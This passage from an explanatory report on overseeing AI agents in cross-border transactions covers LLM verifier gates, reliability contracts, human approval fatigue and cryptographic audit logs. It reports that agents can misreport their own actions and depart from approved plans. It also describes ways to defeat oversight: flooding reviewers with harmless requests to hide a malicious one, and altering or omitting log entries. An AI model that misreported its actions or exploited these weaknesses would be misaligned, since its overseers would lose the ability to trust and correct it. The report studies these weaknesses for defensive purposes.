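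Im also tested gates, which use a model, in this case GPT-4.1 mini, to check a change before the agent makes it. In the weakest configuration, the software recorded an objection and let the change go ahead. In the next, the agent could revise its proposal twice, after which the change went ahead even if the model still objected. Only the full configuration could block the change and hand the case to a person.

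Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the retailer). The full gates did not significantly reduce this rate for either model in either setting. The clearest trend was that GPT-4.1 did worse with gates in retail, where 17 matched pairs of episodes had the right outcome only without gates and four had it only with them. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

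The verifier read a digest of the conversation that cut off each message after 800 characters, and this simple fault may be part of the explanation. Nearly 60% of retail database results exceeded the limit. In one episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a database result, so the verifier could not confirm that the order was still pending and rejected a legitimate change five times. In another, the digest left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity.

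Im found the fault in two episodes but did not measure its overall effect or repair and rerun the gates. The result is therefore evidence only against these gates with a small model as verifier. It does show that a company should test the software that selects an evaluator's evidence as carefully as the evaluator itself.

### A guarantee for a whole session

A verdict on one action doesn't establish how reliable an agent is over a long task. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts that state this reliability as a probability. A contract lists the conditions for starting, the rules and the corrective actions. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a spending limit. It may briefly break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers in time.

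The guarantee has three numbers. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" its contract over a session of a given length if both of these statements hold:

- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever more than a share δ of the soft rules are broken at one step, it gets back within that tolerance in at most k steps.

For example, (0.99, 0.1, 3) means at least a 99% chance of no hard violation, and at least a 99% chance that the agent always recovers within three steps after breaking more than a tenth of its soft rules.

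Recovery matters because small error rates accumulate. If an agent has a 99% chance of complying at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bhardwaj shows that if recovery repairs each violation with probability r, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least

```
1 - T(1 - q)(1 - r)
```

where T is the number of steps and q is the chance of complying at each one. With r = 0.95, this gives 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%.

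In tests covering 1,980 sessions and seven models, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. The leading models recovered from violations every time, but the recovery rate among the others fell as low as 17%. At that rate, the formula guarantees only a 17% chance in the 100-step example, less than the 37% chance that no violation occurs. Bhardwaj also reports that agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without them missed. This comparison is weak because an agent without a contract has no such rules to be checked against.

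Recovery can correct a lapse in tone, but it can't retrieve a contact file that has already reached Singapore. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) warns that if a system recovers by relaxing its threshold after a violation, an attacker can provoke violations until the check is too weak to stop anything. Bhardwaj defines recovery as a sequence of corrective actions, so this objection applies only to systems that implement recovery by relaxing their thresholds.

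### Contracts in a chain

When one agent hands work to another, the contract framework multiplies the probability that each agent keeps its hard rules by the probability that the handoff goes correctly. Suppose each of the three agents in the hypothetical purchase has a 95% chance of keeping its hard rules, and each of the two handoffs has a 99% chance of meeting its conditions. The guarantee for the whole purchase is then 0.95³ × 0.99², or about 84%, so up to about one purchase in six could break a rule.

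Multiplying the agents' separate probabilities assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption in 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the correlation between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not weaken it significantly further.

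When agents tend to fail on the same purchases, multiplying their success rates underestimates how often a chain succeeds if every agent in it must succeed. With a backup check, multiplying the miss rates underestimates how often both checks miss a violation. Suppose two evaluators each miss 5% of violations. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 0.25% of violations. If their errors overlap as much as the Mistral agents' failures did, they both miss about 4.7%, so the second evaluator catches very few of the violations the first one misses. Voting among several evaluators also helps less when their errors overlap.

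Adding up the individual chances of failure gives a chain's highest possible chance of failure, without assuming that failures are independent. In the purchase, three 5% chances and two 1% chances add up to 17%, so the chain is at least 83% reliable, only slightly below the 84% calculated by assuming independence. With less reliable agents, this minimum can be too low to be useful. For four agents that are each 75% reliable, it is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this method by measuring how often groups of agents succeed together, then calculating the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. In a four-stage test, measuring groups of three as well as pairs raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41%.

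Such a certificate is valid only for the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test. If the American payment company upgrades its model, the retailer's certificate no longer applies, and the retailer may not know about the upgrade. The chain guarantee also requires that each agent's contract allow everything the previous agent's contract allows, which three companies under three legal systems can't assume.

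### One message, two correct answers

Suppose an entry in the contact file reads "Anna Weber, purchasing manager", followed by her work email address. This is personal data under the GDPR, but Singapore's data protection statute exempts most business contact information from its main duties. Any question to a judge about whether the entry is "protected personal data" must therefore name the law. The retailer should ask about each law separately and combine the verdicts, as it would with fixed rules.

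Translation can remove a detail that the verdict depends on. German civil law distinguishes *Einwilligung*, consent given beforehand, from *Genehmigung*, approval given afterwards. If software translates both as "consent", an evaluator can't tell whether people agreed before a German firm used their data. A model's error rate on English messages also doesn't establish its error rate on German ones.

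*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) tested a model that scored texts against thirteen legal instruments, including Canadian federal law, Quebec law, municipal documents and international treaties. The model separated every compliant text from every non-compliant one, but the test used only fifteen texts, all labelled by one person. Even if those texts were a random sample, a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%.

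The design also limits what the result means for cross-border rules. The model gives one score for compliance with the whole collection, which doesn't show which law a text breaks. The scoring prompt contains the same summary of three passages from the collection for every text, rather than the provisions most relevant to that text, so the model must rely largely on its general knowledge of law.

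Canadian courts can also settle conflicts between federal, provincial and municipal rules. No court can make final rulings on both European and Singaporean law, so there may be no single correct label for a message that both laws cover. A company can still measure an evaluator's errors under each law separately, using examples labelled by lawyers qualified in that jurisdiction. The lawyers will disagree on some examples, as Im's annotators did with a policy much shorter than the GDPR. The company should keep those cases apart instead of averaging them into one score.

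### What local testing can establish

Probabilistic evaluators can check rules that code can't express, such as a ban on misleading sales messages. For a rule like that, the realistic alternatives are to have a person read every message or to check none. An evaluator that catches some of the misleading messages can be worth using if the company knows how reliable it is.

One way to judge an evaluator's reliability is to check its calibration, meaning whether its scores match the frequency of violations. Among 1,000 messages that it scores at 10%, about 100 should break the rule. If the evaluator is calibrated, the company can set its threshold according to what each mistake would cost. If an unlawful export would cost the retailer $100,000 and wrongly blocking a lawful one would cost $500, blocking is cheaper on average whenever the probability of a violation exceeds about 0.5%. *Governing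 What You Cannot Observe* supports such caution, since a person can reverse a wrongful refusal but often can't undo the harm from a wrongful approval.

A threshold that low works only if scores are accurate at very small probabilities, where companies have the fewest examples. Random checks of approved actions won't supply those examples. In the earlier case, the evaluator allowed 97,907 actions, only five of which were violations, so a lawyer who read 300 at random would almost certainly find none. Inserting known violations is more efficient. If the evaluator catches all 300 test violations, the company can be 95% confident that the evaluator misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind.

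An attacker may use a kind of message that wasn't in the test. The test messages should therefore include attempts at evasion and cover the languages and products that the agents deal with. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the evaluator's evidence. Even then, a good result shows only that the evaluator agrees with the lawyers who labelled the examples. If a European court later reads the export rule differently, the retailer will have to relabel its examples and measure the error rates again.

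## When does human approval stop a violation?

Human approval stops a violation when a reviewer recognises it and refuses the action before it takes effect. Reviewers often have too little information to recognise a violation, or get so many requests that they stop reading them. When an action crosses a border, the person with the power to refuse may work for a different company from the person who knows the relevant law.

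### Four forms of human control

A company can have a person review an agent's task at different points. The timing affects what the reviewer sees and how much a refusal can prevent.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One proposed step, such as a payment of $48,000 to a particular account | That step, but not the steps before it |
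| Approval of a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The whole task, or any step the reviewer removes |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Steps as they happen, or shortly afterwards | Only the steps that remain |
| Waiting period | A finished deal that has not yet taken full effect | Whatever is still on hold |

A request to approve one action can include exact details but may lack context. If an order is split in two, for example, each half looks fine unless the request also shows the total so far. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. The software should therefore copy the amount and account number from the payment order, not from the agent's description of it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, include a similar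 requirement in their scale of autonomy for financial agents. At the level where a person approves every material action, that person must see the specific resource the action will affect.

Approving a plan lets the retailer's manager object to buying personal data at all, before the agent contacts anyone. But the plan can't name the seller, the price or the account, because the agent only learns these during the task. The agent may also depart from the plan. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Software can reduce this risk by comparing each later action with the approved plan and asking for approval again when they differ.

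A supervisor can interrupt an agent only after noticing that something is wrong, and can't recall a file the agent has already sent. OpenAI could presumably have halted its agents at any point during their attack on Hugging Face in July, but it didn't identify them until a week after the attack ended. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overwhelmed faster than people can intervene.

During the recommended clearance period, a deal goes through unless someone stops it, whereas a deal that needs approval doesn't proceed until a reviewer responds. If the payment company holds the $48,000 for 24 hours, the retailer can cancel in that time and keep its money. But cancelling doesn't bring back data that the German firm has already sent, so the file has to wait as well. The contract should also let either company withdraw during the period, since cancelling could otherwise be a breach.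 Software can use the delay to repeat the spending and sanctions checks just before it releases the money.

### How many alerts can a person review?

The evaluator in the previous section flagged 2,093 of 100,000 actions, and 95 of those alerts were real violations. At three minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about 105 hours. If agents take 100,000 actions a week and a reviewer can concentrate for 30 hours a week, the company needs four reviewers. They would spend about 66 minutes for every real violation flagged.

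Three minutes is enough to compare an account number with an invoice, but not to decide whether a German firm had a lawful basis for exporting personal data. If one alert in 20 needed an hour of a lawyer's time, the total review time would nearly double.

A more accurate evaluator can save more time than extra staff. Cutting its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 195 alerts, which one person could review in under ten hours.

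Alerts also arrive unevenly, so they can come in faster than a reviewer can handle them. A reviewer who takes three minutes per alert can handle 20 an hour. If agents produce 30 an hour, 80 will be waiting after eight hours, and the company has to decide what happens to the ones nobody answers. Treating an unanswered alert as a refusal is safer, but it delays lawful business and gives managers a reason to press for quick approvals.

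### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests. Rest may cure the fatigue, but a rested reviewer can still trust the system too much.

Mitchell and her co-authors gather evidence on both from research on aviation, office software and coding agents. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. In more recent studies they cite, developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests, and had trouble fixing even simple faults in code they had not written. Experts also relied too heavily on AI when working slightly outside their expertise,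 such as in an unfamiliar programming language.

People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Software could reduce this effect by asking for the reviewer's judgement before showing the agent's recommendation.

The person approving an action often has a stake in it. Mitchell and her co-authors point out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. A marketing manager who wants the contact file is therefore a poor choice to judge whether the retailer may lawfully import it.

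This position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. It makes a good case that attention and skill decline as people use automated tools, but a company can't use it to estimate how many unlawful purchases its reviewers would miss.

### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* cites an early figure from Anthropic that users approved 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

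Neither figure shows how many dangerous commands got through. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands, but so would a careless one who refused 3% at random. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the 39% isn't a rate of detected violations.

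The approval rate also leaves out permission requests that users turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users can avoid constant prompts by confining the agent's tools to a sandbox or by using a setting that disables every permission request. By the company's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

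Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to write code in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, which has a classifier check most actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

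Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the fall, but it doesn't explain why testers refused so few near the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were obviously dangerous and of the kind the classifier is built to block, so the test doesn't show whether people or software would do better with an export of personal data that might be illegal.

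Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because people who choose auto mode may have different habits and tasks.

The company used these results to justify a change to its own product, so independent replication would be valuable. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

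### When more review lets more through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how a reviewer's fatigue could make a stricter system less safe. The study uses 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

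```
r = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, n - C))
```

where n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th request, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should send to the reviewer.

| Capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when sending everything |
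|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in each case, because routine requests used up attention needed for dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. By 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time, which was also its highest success rate against the stricter guard. The comparison assumes that the more lenient guard would still send the malicious action to the reviewer.

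Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every violation, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which suggests that the curve starts far too high. If real reviewers miss most violations even when fresh, sending them fewer requests will help only a little.

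The order of requests also matters. In the simulation, routine requests do harm when they reach the reviewer before a dangerous one. If software put the riskiest requests first, extra low-risk requests at the end would take up the reviewer's time but would not weaken the earlier reviews. This could work for a batch of invoices if the risk scores are good, but not for agents that each need an answer before they can continue.

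Turan also had a language model label the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement among the roles was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Since the roles were meant to differ, the result is weak evidence of how often human reviewers would disagree. But it illustrates that a company can't count a reviewer's mistakes until it has decided how much risk it will accept.

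### What the law and official guidance ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

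Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Even then, Article 14 would not cover the retailer's purchase, which is not a high-risk use.

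Mitchell and her co-authors object that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether anyone could do it at every decision. Article 14 is open to this objection because a reviewer who knows about automation bias still has no more than three minutes per alert.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has guidance specifically for agents. It published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it in June. The framework is voluntary, as Mondaq notes. It advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. In the January version, IMDA gave payments and messages to outsiders as examples, and also recommended approval for unusual behaviour and for purchases above an amount the user sets. The retailer's payment and the German firm's file transfer would both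 need approval under this advice.

The January version also recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs. Short requests are easier on a tired reviewer, but a summary can leave out the fact that matters, as happened under the 800-character limit in Im's tests of automated gates. A short request that links to the original documents would be a reasonable compromise.

In version 1.5, IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, divided its own IT support tickets. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

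| Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | The agent proposes a repair, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | People do the work without the agent |

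Engineers therefore approve 300 of every 1,000 tickets instead of all of them, and can spend more time on each. The claim that every action in the automated group is reversible is weak. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but the next audit may come days later, and the employee may have read the files by then. The employee who asked for the access also has no reason to object. The division of work is sensible, but the case study gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how well it performs.

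### Reviewers in three countries

In the hypothetical purchase, each company's reviewer has authority over only part of the deal. The retailer's manager in Singapore can refuse to pay, but can't give the German firm a lawful basis for exporting the data. The manager's approval may even be used against the retailer later, as evidence that it authorised the deal.

The manager may also know little about European data protection law. A Singapore lawyer who knows their own country's privacy statute could, like the developer with an unfamiliar programming language, be confident enough to decide but not expert enough to spot a mistake in the agent's summary of the GDPR. Each question should go to somebody qualified to answer it. The German firm's data protection officer can review the export, the payment company's sanctions staff the payee, and the retailer the price. Each approval should cover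 exact terms, so that a change of price or account requires a new approval.

These people are rarely at work at the same time. If all three offices are open from nine to five, Singapore and Berlin overlap for one hour in winter, Berlin and New York overlap for two, and Singapore and New York don't overlap at all.

Suppose the payment company, in New York, notices at 3 p.m. on a Friday that the account name doesn't match the invoice, and asks the retailer in Singapore about it. It is 4 a.m. on Saturday there, and the retailer's staff will read the question at 9 a.m. on Monday, 53 hours after it was sent. A 24-hour waiting period would have ended by then. The companies could count the period in working days at the reviewer's office, or pay for someone to be on call. They could also agree that an unanswered question extends the hold.

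### Fewer requests and planted errors

The simplest way to protect reviewers' attention is to send them only consequential actions. Fixed rules can select many of these, such as payments to a new account or any transfer of data to another company. Attackers may keep each action just below a rule's threshold, so the rules should also cover running totals. If an agent produces more requests than its reviewers can handle, the software should pause the agent instead of letting the queue grow. As a related limit, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

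Mitchell and her co-authors recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important moments. For the contact file, the reviewer might have to type the lawful basis for the export instead of clicking a button. They also want companies to preserve the skills that review depends on, for example by having staff do some of the work without the agent.

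To test whether reviewers catch violations, a company can plant known ones among the alerts, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Adding 50 of these to the 2,093 alerts would take reviewers another two and a half hours. If they caught 45, the company could be 95% confident that they catch between about 78% and 97% of violations of that kind. The software must prevent planted actions from running, and reviewers must not be able to tell them from real ones. The method also needs cases with a clear right answer, so it can't measure performance on legal questions that experts disagree about.

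Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework adds advice to monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Hsu and colleagues go further and would reject a company's claim about an agent's level of autonomy if its approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". As with Claude Code, rejection rates alone are weak evidence, because they depend on how many of the actions break a rule. If managers set a target for rejections, reviewers can meet it by refusing lawful purchases. Response times can expose some careless reviews, since nobody can read a ten-page contract in two seconds, but a slow response may only mean that the reviewer was away.

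The retailer can run these tests on its own staff, but it can test the payment company's sanctions reviewers only if that company agrees. Their contract could require the payment company to plant errors regularly and share the results.

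## What does a cryptographic audit record prove?

A cryptographic audit record can prove that an entry has not changed since a certain time and that the holder of a certain key signed it. It can't prove that the entry was true or that the log includes everything that happened. Those gaps matter more in disputes between companies than in disputes within one, because each log usually belongs to one side.

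### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns any file or message into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the message hasn't changed since. The signature links the message to a key, so something else, such as a register, has to link the key to a company.

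A hash chain protects the order of a log as well as its entries. Each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

```
h(0) = a fixed starting value
h(i) = H( h(i-1) ‖ r(i) )
```

Here r(i) is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. In *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising and logging agents' actions, each entry also covers hashes of the proposed action and the policy in force, so substituting a different rule later would break the chain.

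The retailer's log of the contact-file purchase might look like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spending check allows an order for $48,000 under policy version 7 | start | a41f |
| 2 | Purchasing agent delegates the payment | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Payment agent reports that it has paid | 7c09 | e2b6 |
| 4 | File arrives, with its hash | e2b6 | 15d8 |

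Suppose an employee later changes the price in entry 1 to $45,000. The changed entry has the hash 90be, but the log still lists a41f. A program that replays the chain and reports the first mismatch, like the one in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), would stop at entry 1.

An employee who controls the whole log can recompute all four hashes. The chain then verifies again, but it ends in c377 instead of 15d8. Signing the entries wouldn't prevent this if the employee can also use the retailer's signing key. To detect the change, someone outside the retailer needs a copy of 15d8, called a checkpoint. The retailer could send the German firm a new checkpoint every evening, so that only that day's entries could be changed undetected.

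A checkpoint also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the log. Without one, a shortened chain still passes verification, and the checker in *PerceptFence* (2026) accepts even an empty log.

### One entry among a million

To check one entry against a checkpoint, an auditor has to replay every later link of a hash chain. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes e1 to e4:

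```
root = H( H(e1 ‖ e2) ‖ H(e3 ‖ e4) )
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the retailer supplies the entry, e4 and H(e1 ‖ e2). The auditor computes the root and compares it with the checkpoint, without seeing the other entries.

Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million entries need 20 rounds (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The proof contains one 32-byte hash per round, or 640 bytes in total.

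Building the tree also takes little computing power and memory. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that its system processed over 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

### Facts signed by outside institutions

A log is more useful if it contains the evidence for a decision as well as the verdict. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes collecting that evidence from independent institutions, as a pharmacist might require a valid licence and a check for drug interactions before dispensing a controlled drug. The agent can plan freely but has no power to carry out the action itself. Applied to the release of the contact file, the procedure would work as follows:

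1. The German firm's agent asks a control service, called the hub, for permission to send the file. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from outside. A law firm might confirm that both companies have signed the contract terms for the export, and a bank that $48,000 has arrived. Each signature covers the fact, the source's name, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
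3. The hub checks every signature against a public key it already holds. It rejects the request if a statement is missing, has expired or carries another request's identifier.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the verified facts and refuses unless the policy permits the action.
5. If the verdict is ALLOW, the hub sends the file or gives the agent a token that permits only this transfer. It logs the decision and the signed statements.
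6. After the transfer, the hub issues a signed receipt.

An auditor can later check the signatures and run the same policy on the same facts, which AgenticRei's sparser log doesn't allow.

The receipt can be a condition of another action. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent may prescribe for a transferred patient only if it has a receipt showing that the earlier records were released. In the invented purchase, releasing the file could require a receipt for the payment.

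The agent can't forge a statement from the bank, because it doesn't have the bank's key. But the hub checks only that the bank signed the statement, and the bank could be mistaken or compromised. Facts can also change before a statement expires. Short expiry times reduce that risk but require more requests to the institutions. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no measurements, and suggests the method for high-stakes actions, since collecting so many statements would be too slow for routine ones.

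### Decision records and anchored logs

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, proposes a lighter artifact called a policy decision record, a short signed token that records whether a policy engine approved a particular request. It includes the request's hash, the intended recipient, an expiry time and any tighter limits the engine imposed.

Suppose the retailer's policy engine approves a payment of $48,000 to the German firm. Before paying, the payment company checks the signature, the recipient and the expiry time, then hashes the order it received and compares the result with the hash in the token. If the agent has switched to a different account, the hashes differ and the payment company refuses. Both companies have to format the order identically, because "48000" and "48,000.00" give different hashes.

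*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes that each agent publish a hash of its policy and sign a log of its actions. Software can group the log entries into Merkle trees and anchor them by writing the roots to a ledger that several parties maintain together. Li applies this design to a merger in which agents from several countries redact documents. If an agent exposes confidential data, the firms could trace which agent made the error and what policy it had declared. This is a vision paper and reports no measurements.

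| | Policy decision record | Log anchored on a shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| When it is made | Before the action | During or after the action |
| What it proves | A particular engine approved this exact request | These entries existed in this form by the time of anchoring |
| Can it stop a violation? | Yes, if the company carrying out the action insists on it | No |
| What it leaves open | Whether the action happened | Whether the entries are true and complete |

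Anchoring is most useful when the company that runs the log is a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about AWS CloudTrail, whose integrity checks rely on trusting Amazon. A checkpoint held by the other company or a timestamping service can serve the same purpose as a shared ledger.

Algithami's record identifies the engine but not the policy version, so an auditor couldn't tell from the token which rules the engine applied. Adding a hash of the policy would fix this, and the company could then anchor the token with the rest of its log.

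### Three grades of evidence

A signature from the retailer's policy engine doesn't prove that the engine ran the right program. *Computational Jurisprudence* distinguishes three grades of evidence that it did. The paper's measurements cover other parts of its design, so the drawbacks described below are those of each technique in general.

| Grade | How it works | Cost | What others have to trust |
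|---|---|---|---|
| Attested by trusted hardware | A processor runs the check in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the program | Special hardware, and usually a modest slowdown | The chip's maker, and the security of the chip |
| Accepted unless challenged | The company publishes a result, which becomes final unless somebody disproves it in time | Little computing, but a waiting period and often a deposit | That an honest party has the data, repeats the check and objects in time |
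| Proved by zero-knowledge argument | Software produces a mathematical proof of the verdict without revealing the private inputs | Producing the proof can take thousands of times as much computing as the check, though verifying it is usually quick | The mathematics, and the program that encodes the rule |

Hawkins (2026) notes in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* that an ordinary key works just as well for an agent that someone has secretly modified. Trusted hardware addresses this weakness through attestation, which lets the payment company require the version of the program that it reviewed. However, researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware or to forge its attestations.

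A system that accepts results unless someone challenges them works badly when the problem is missing evidence. The first version of *PACT* (2026), a proposed internet standard for contracts between agents, had no remedy for non-delivery, because a buyer couldn't prove fraud from the absence of evidence. A cheated buyer also received none of the seller's forfeited deposit. By default, the revised draft releases payment after verification, and it compensates the buyer first.

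A zero-knowledge proof could let the retailer show that the price was within its limit without revealing the limit to the German firm. It can also link payment to delivery. The x402 protocol for web payments by agents doesn't itself stop a seller from taking the money and sending nothing. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a forum post, describes a design that makes payment conditional on a proof. For the contact file, the software might prove that the German firm had supplied a file with the agreed hash, but not that the people listed in it had consented.

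### When the log is false or incomplete

None of these techniques helps if an entry is false when the software writes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a program that runs coding agents. They added a hash chain to its log, then made aider omit the language model's reply from the log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

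A review of 16 agent frameworks, which used a language model to read the code, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A check with another company's model gave the same overall result.

A log can omit events even when no one has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, then saves a log that omits both the reply and the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

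Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, the best-performing model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

The researchers then compared each log with a second one, in which their test environment recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model. In a test with rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The model provider's stored copies matched the second log exactly, so a provider could perhaps serve as the second source. All of these runs were coding tasks, so the detection rate may not apply to purchases.

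Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a company's own log can't show that it is complete, however well it is signed. For example, the retailer might claim that a manager approved every export of personal data, and its log might list three exports, all approved. There may have been only those three, or there may also have been a fourth that nobody approved or logged. The log and its valid signatures would be the same in either case, so an auditor who has only the log can't confirm the claim.

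Disproving the claim takes less evidence than proving it. One export without approval is enough, provided that the auditor has a complete and independent list of approvals. Without that list, the right verdict is "undecidable". Zhao gives an example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

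Zhao therefore recommends that, before an audit begins, companies specify the policy, the period, the records and who writes them. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically once the Act's postponed rules on those systems apply, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Receipts from the other company

When an agent deals with another company, that company is a second source of evidence about what the agent did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the company's service sign a receipt for what it received and did. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The agent's authorisation token contains the owner's encryption key, and the token's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.

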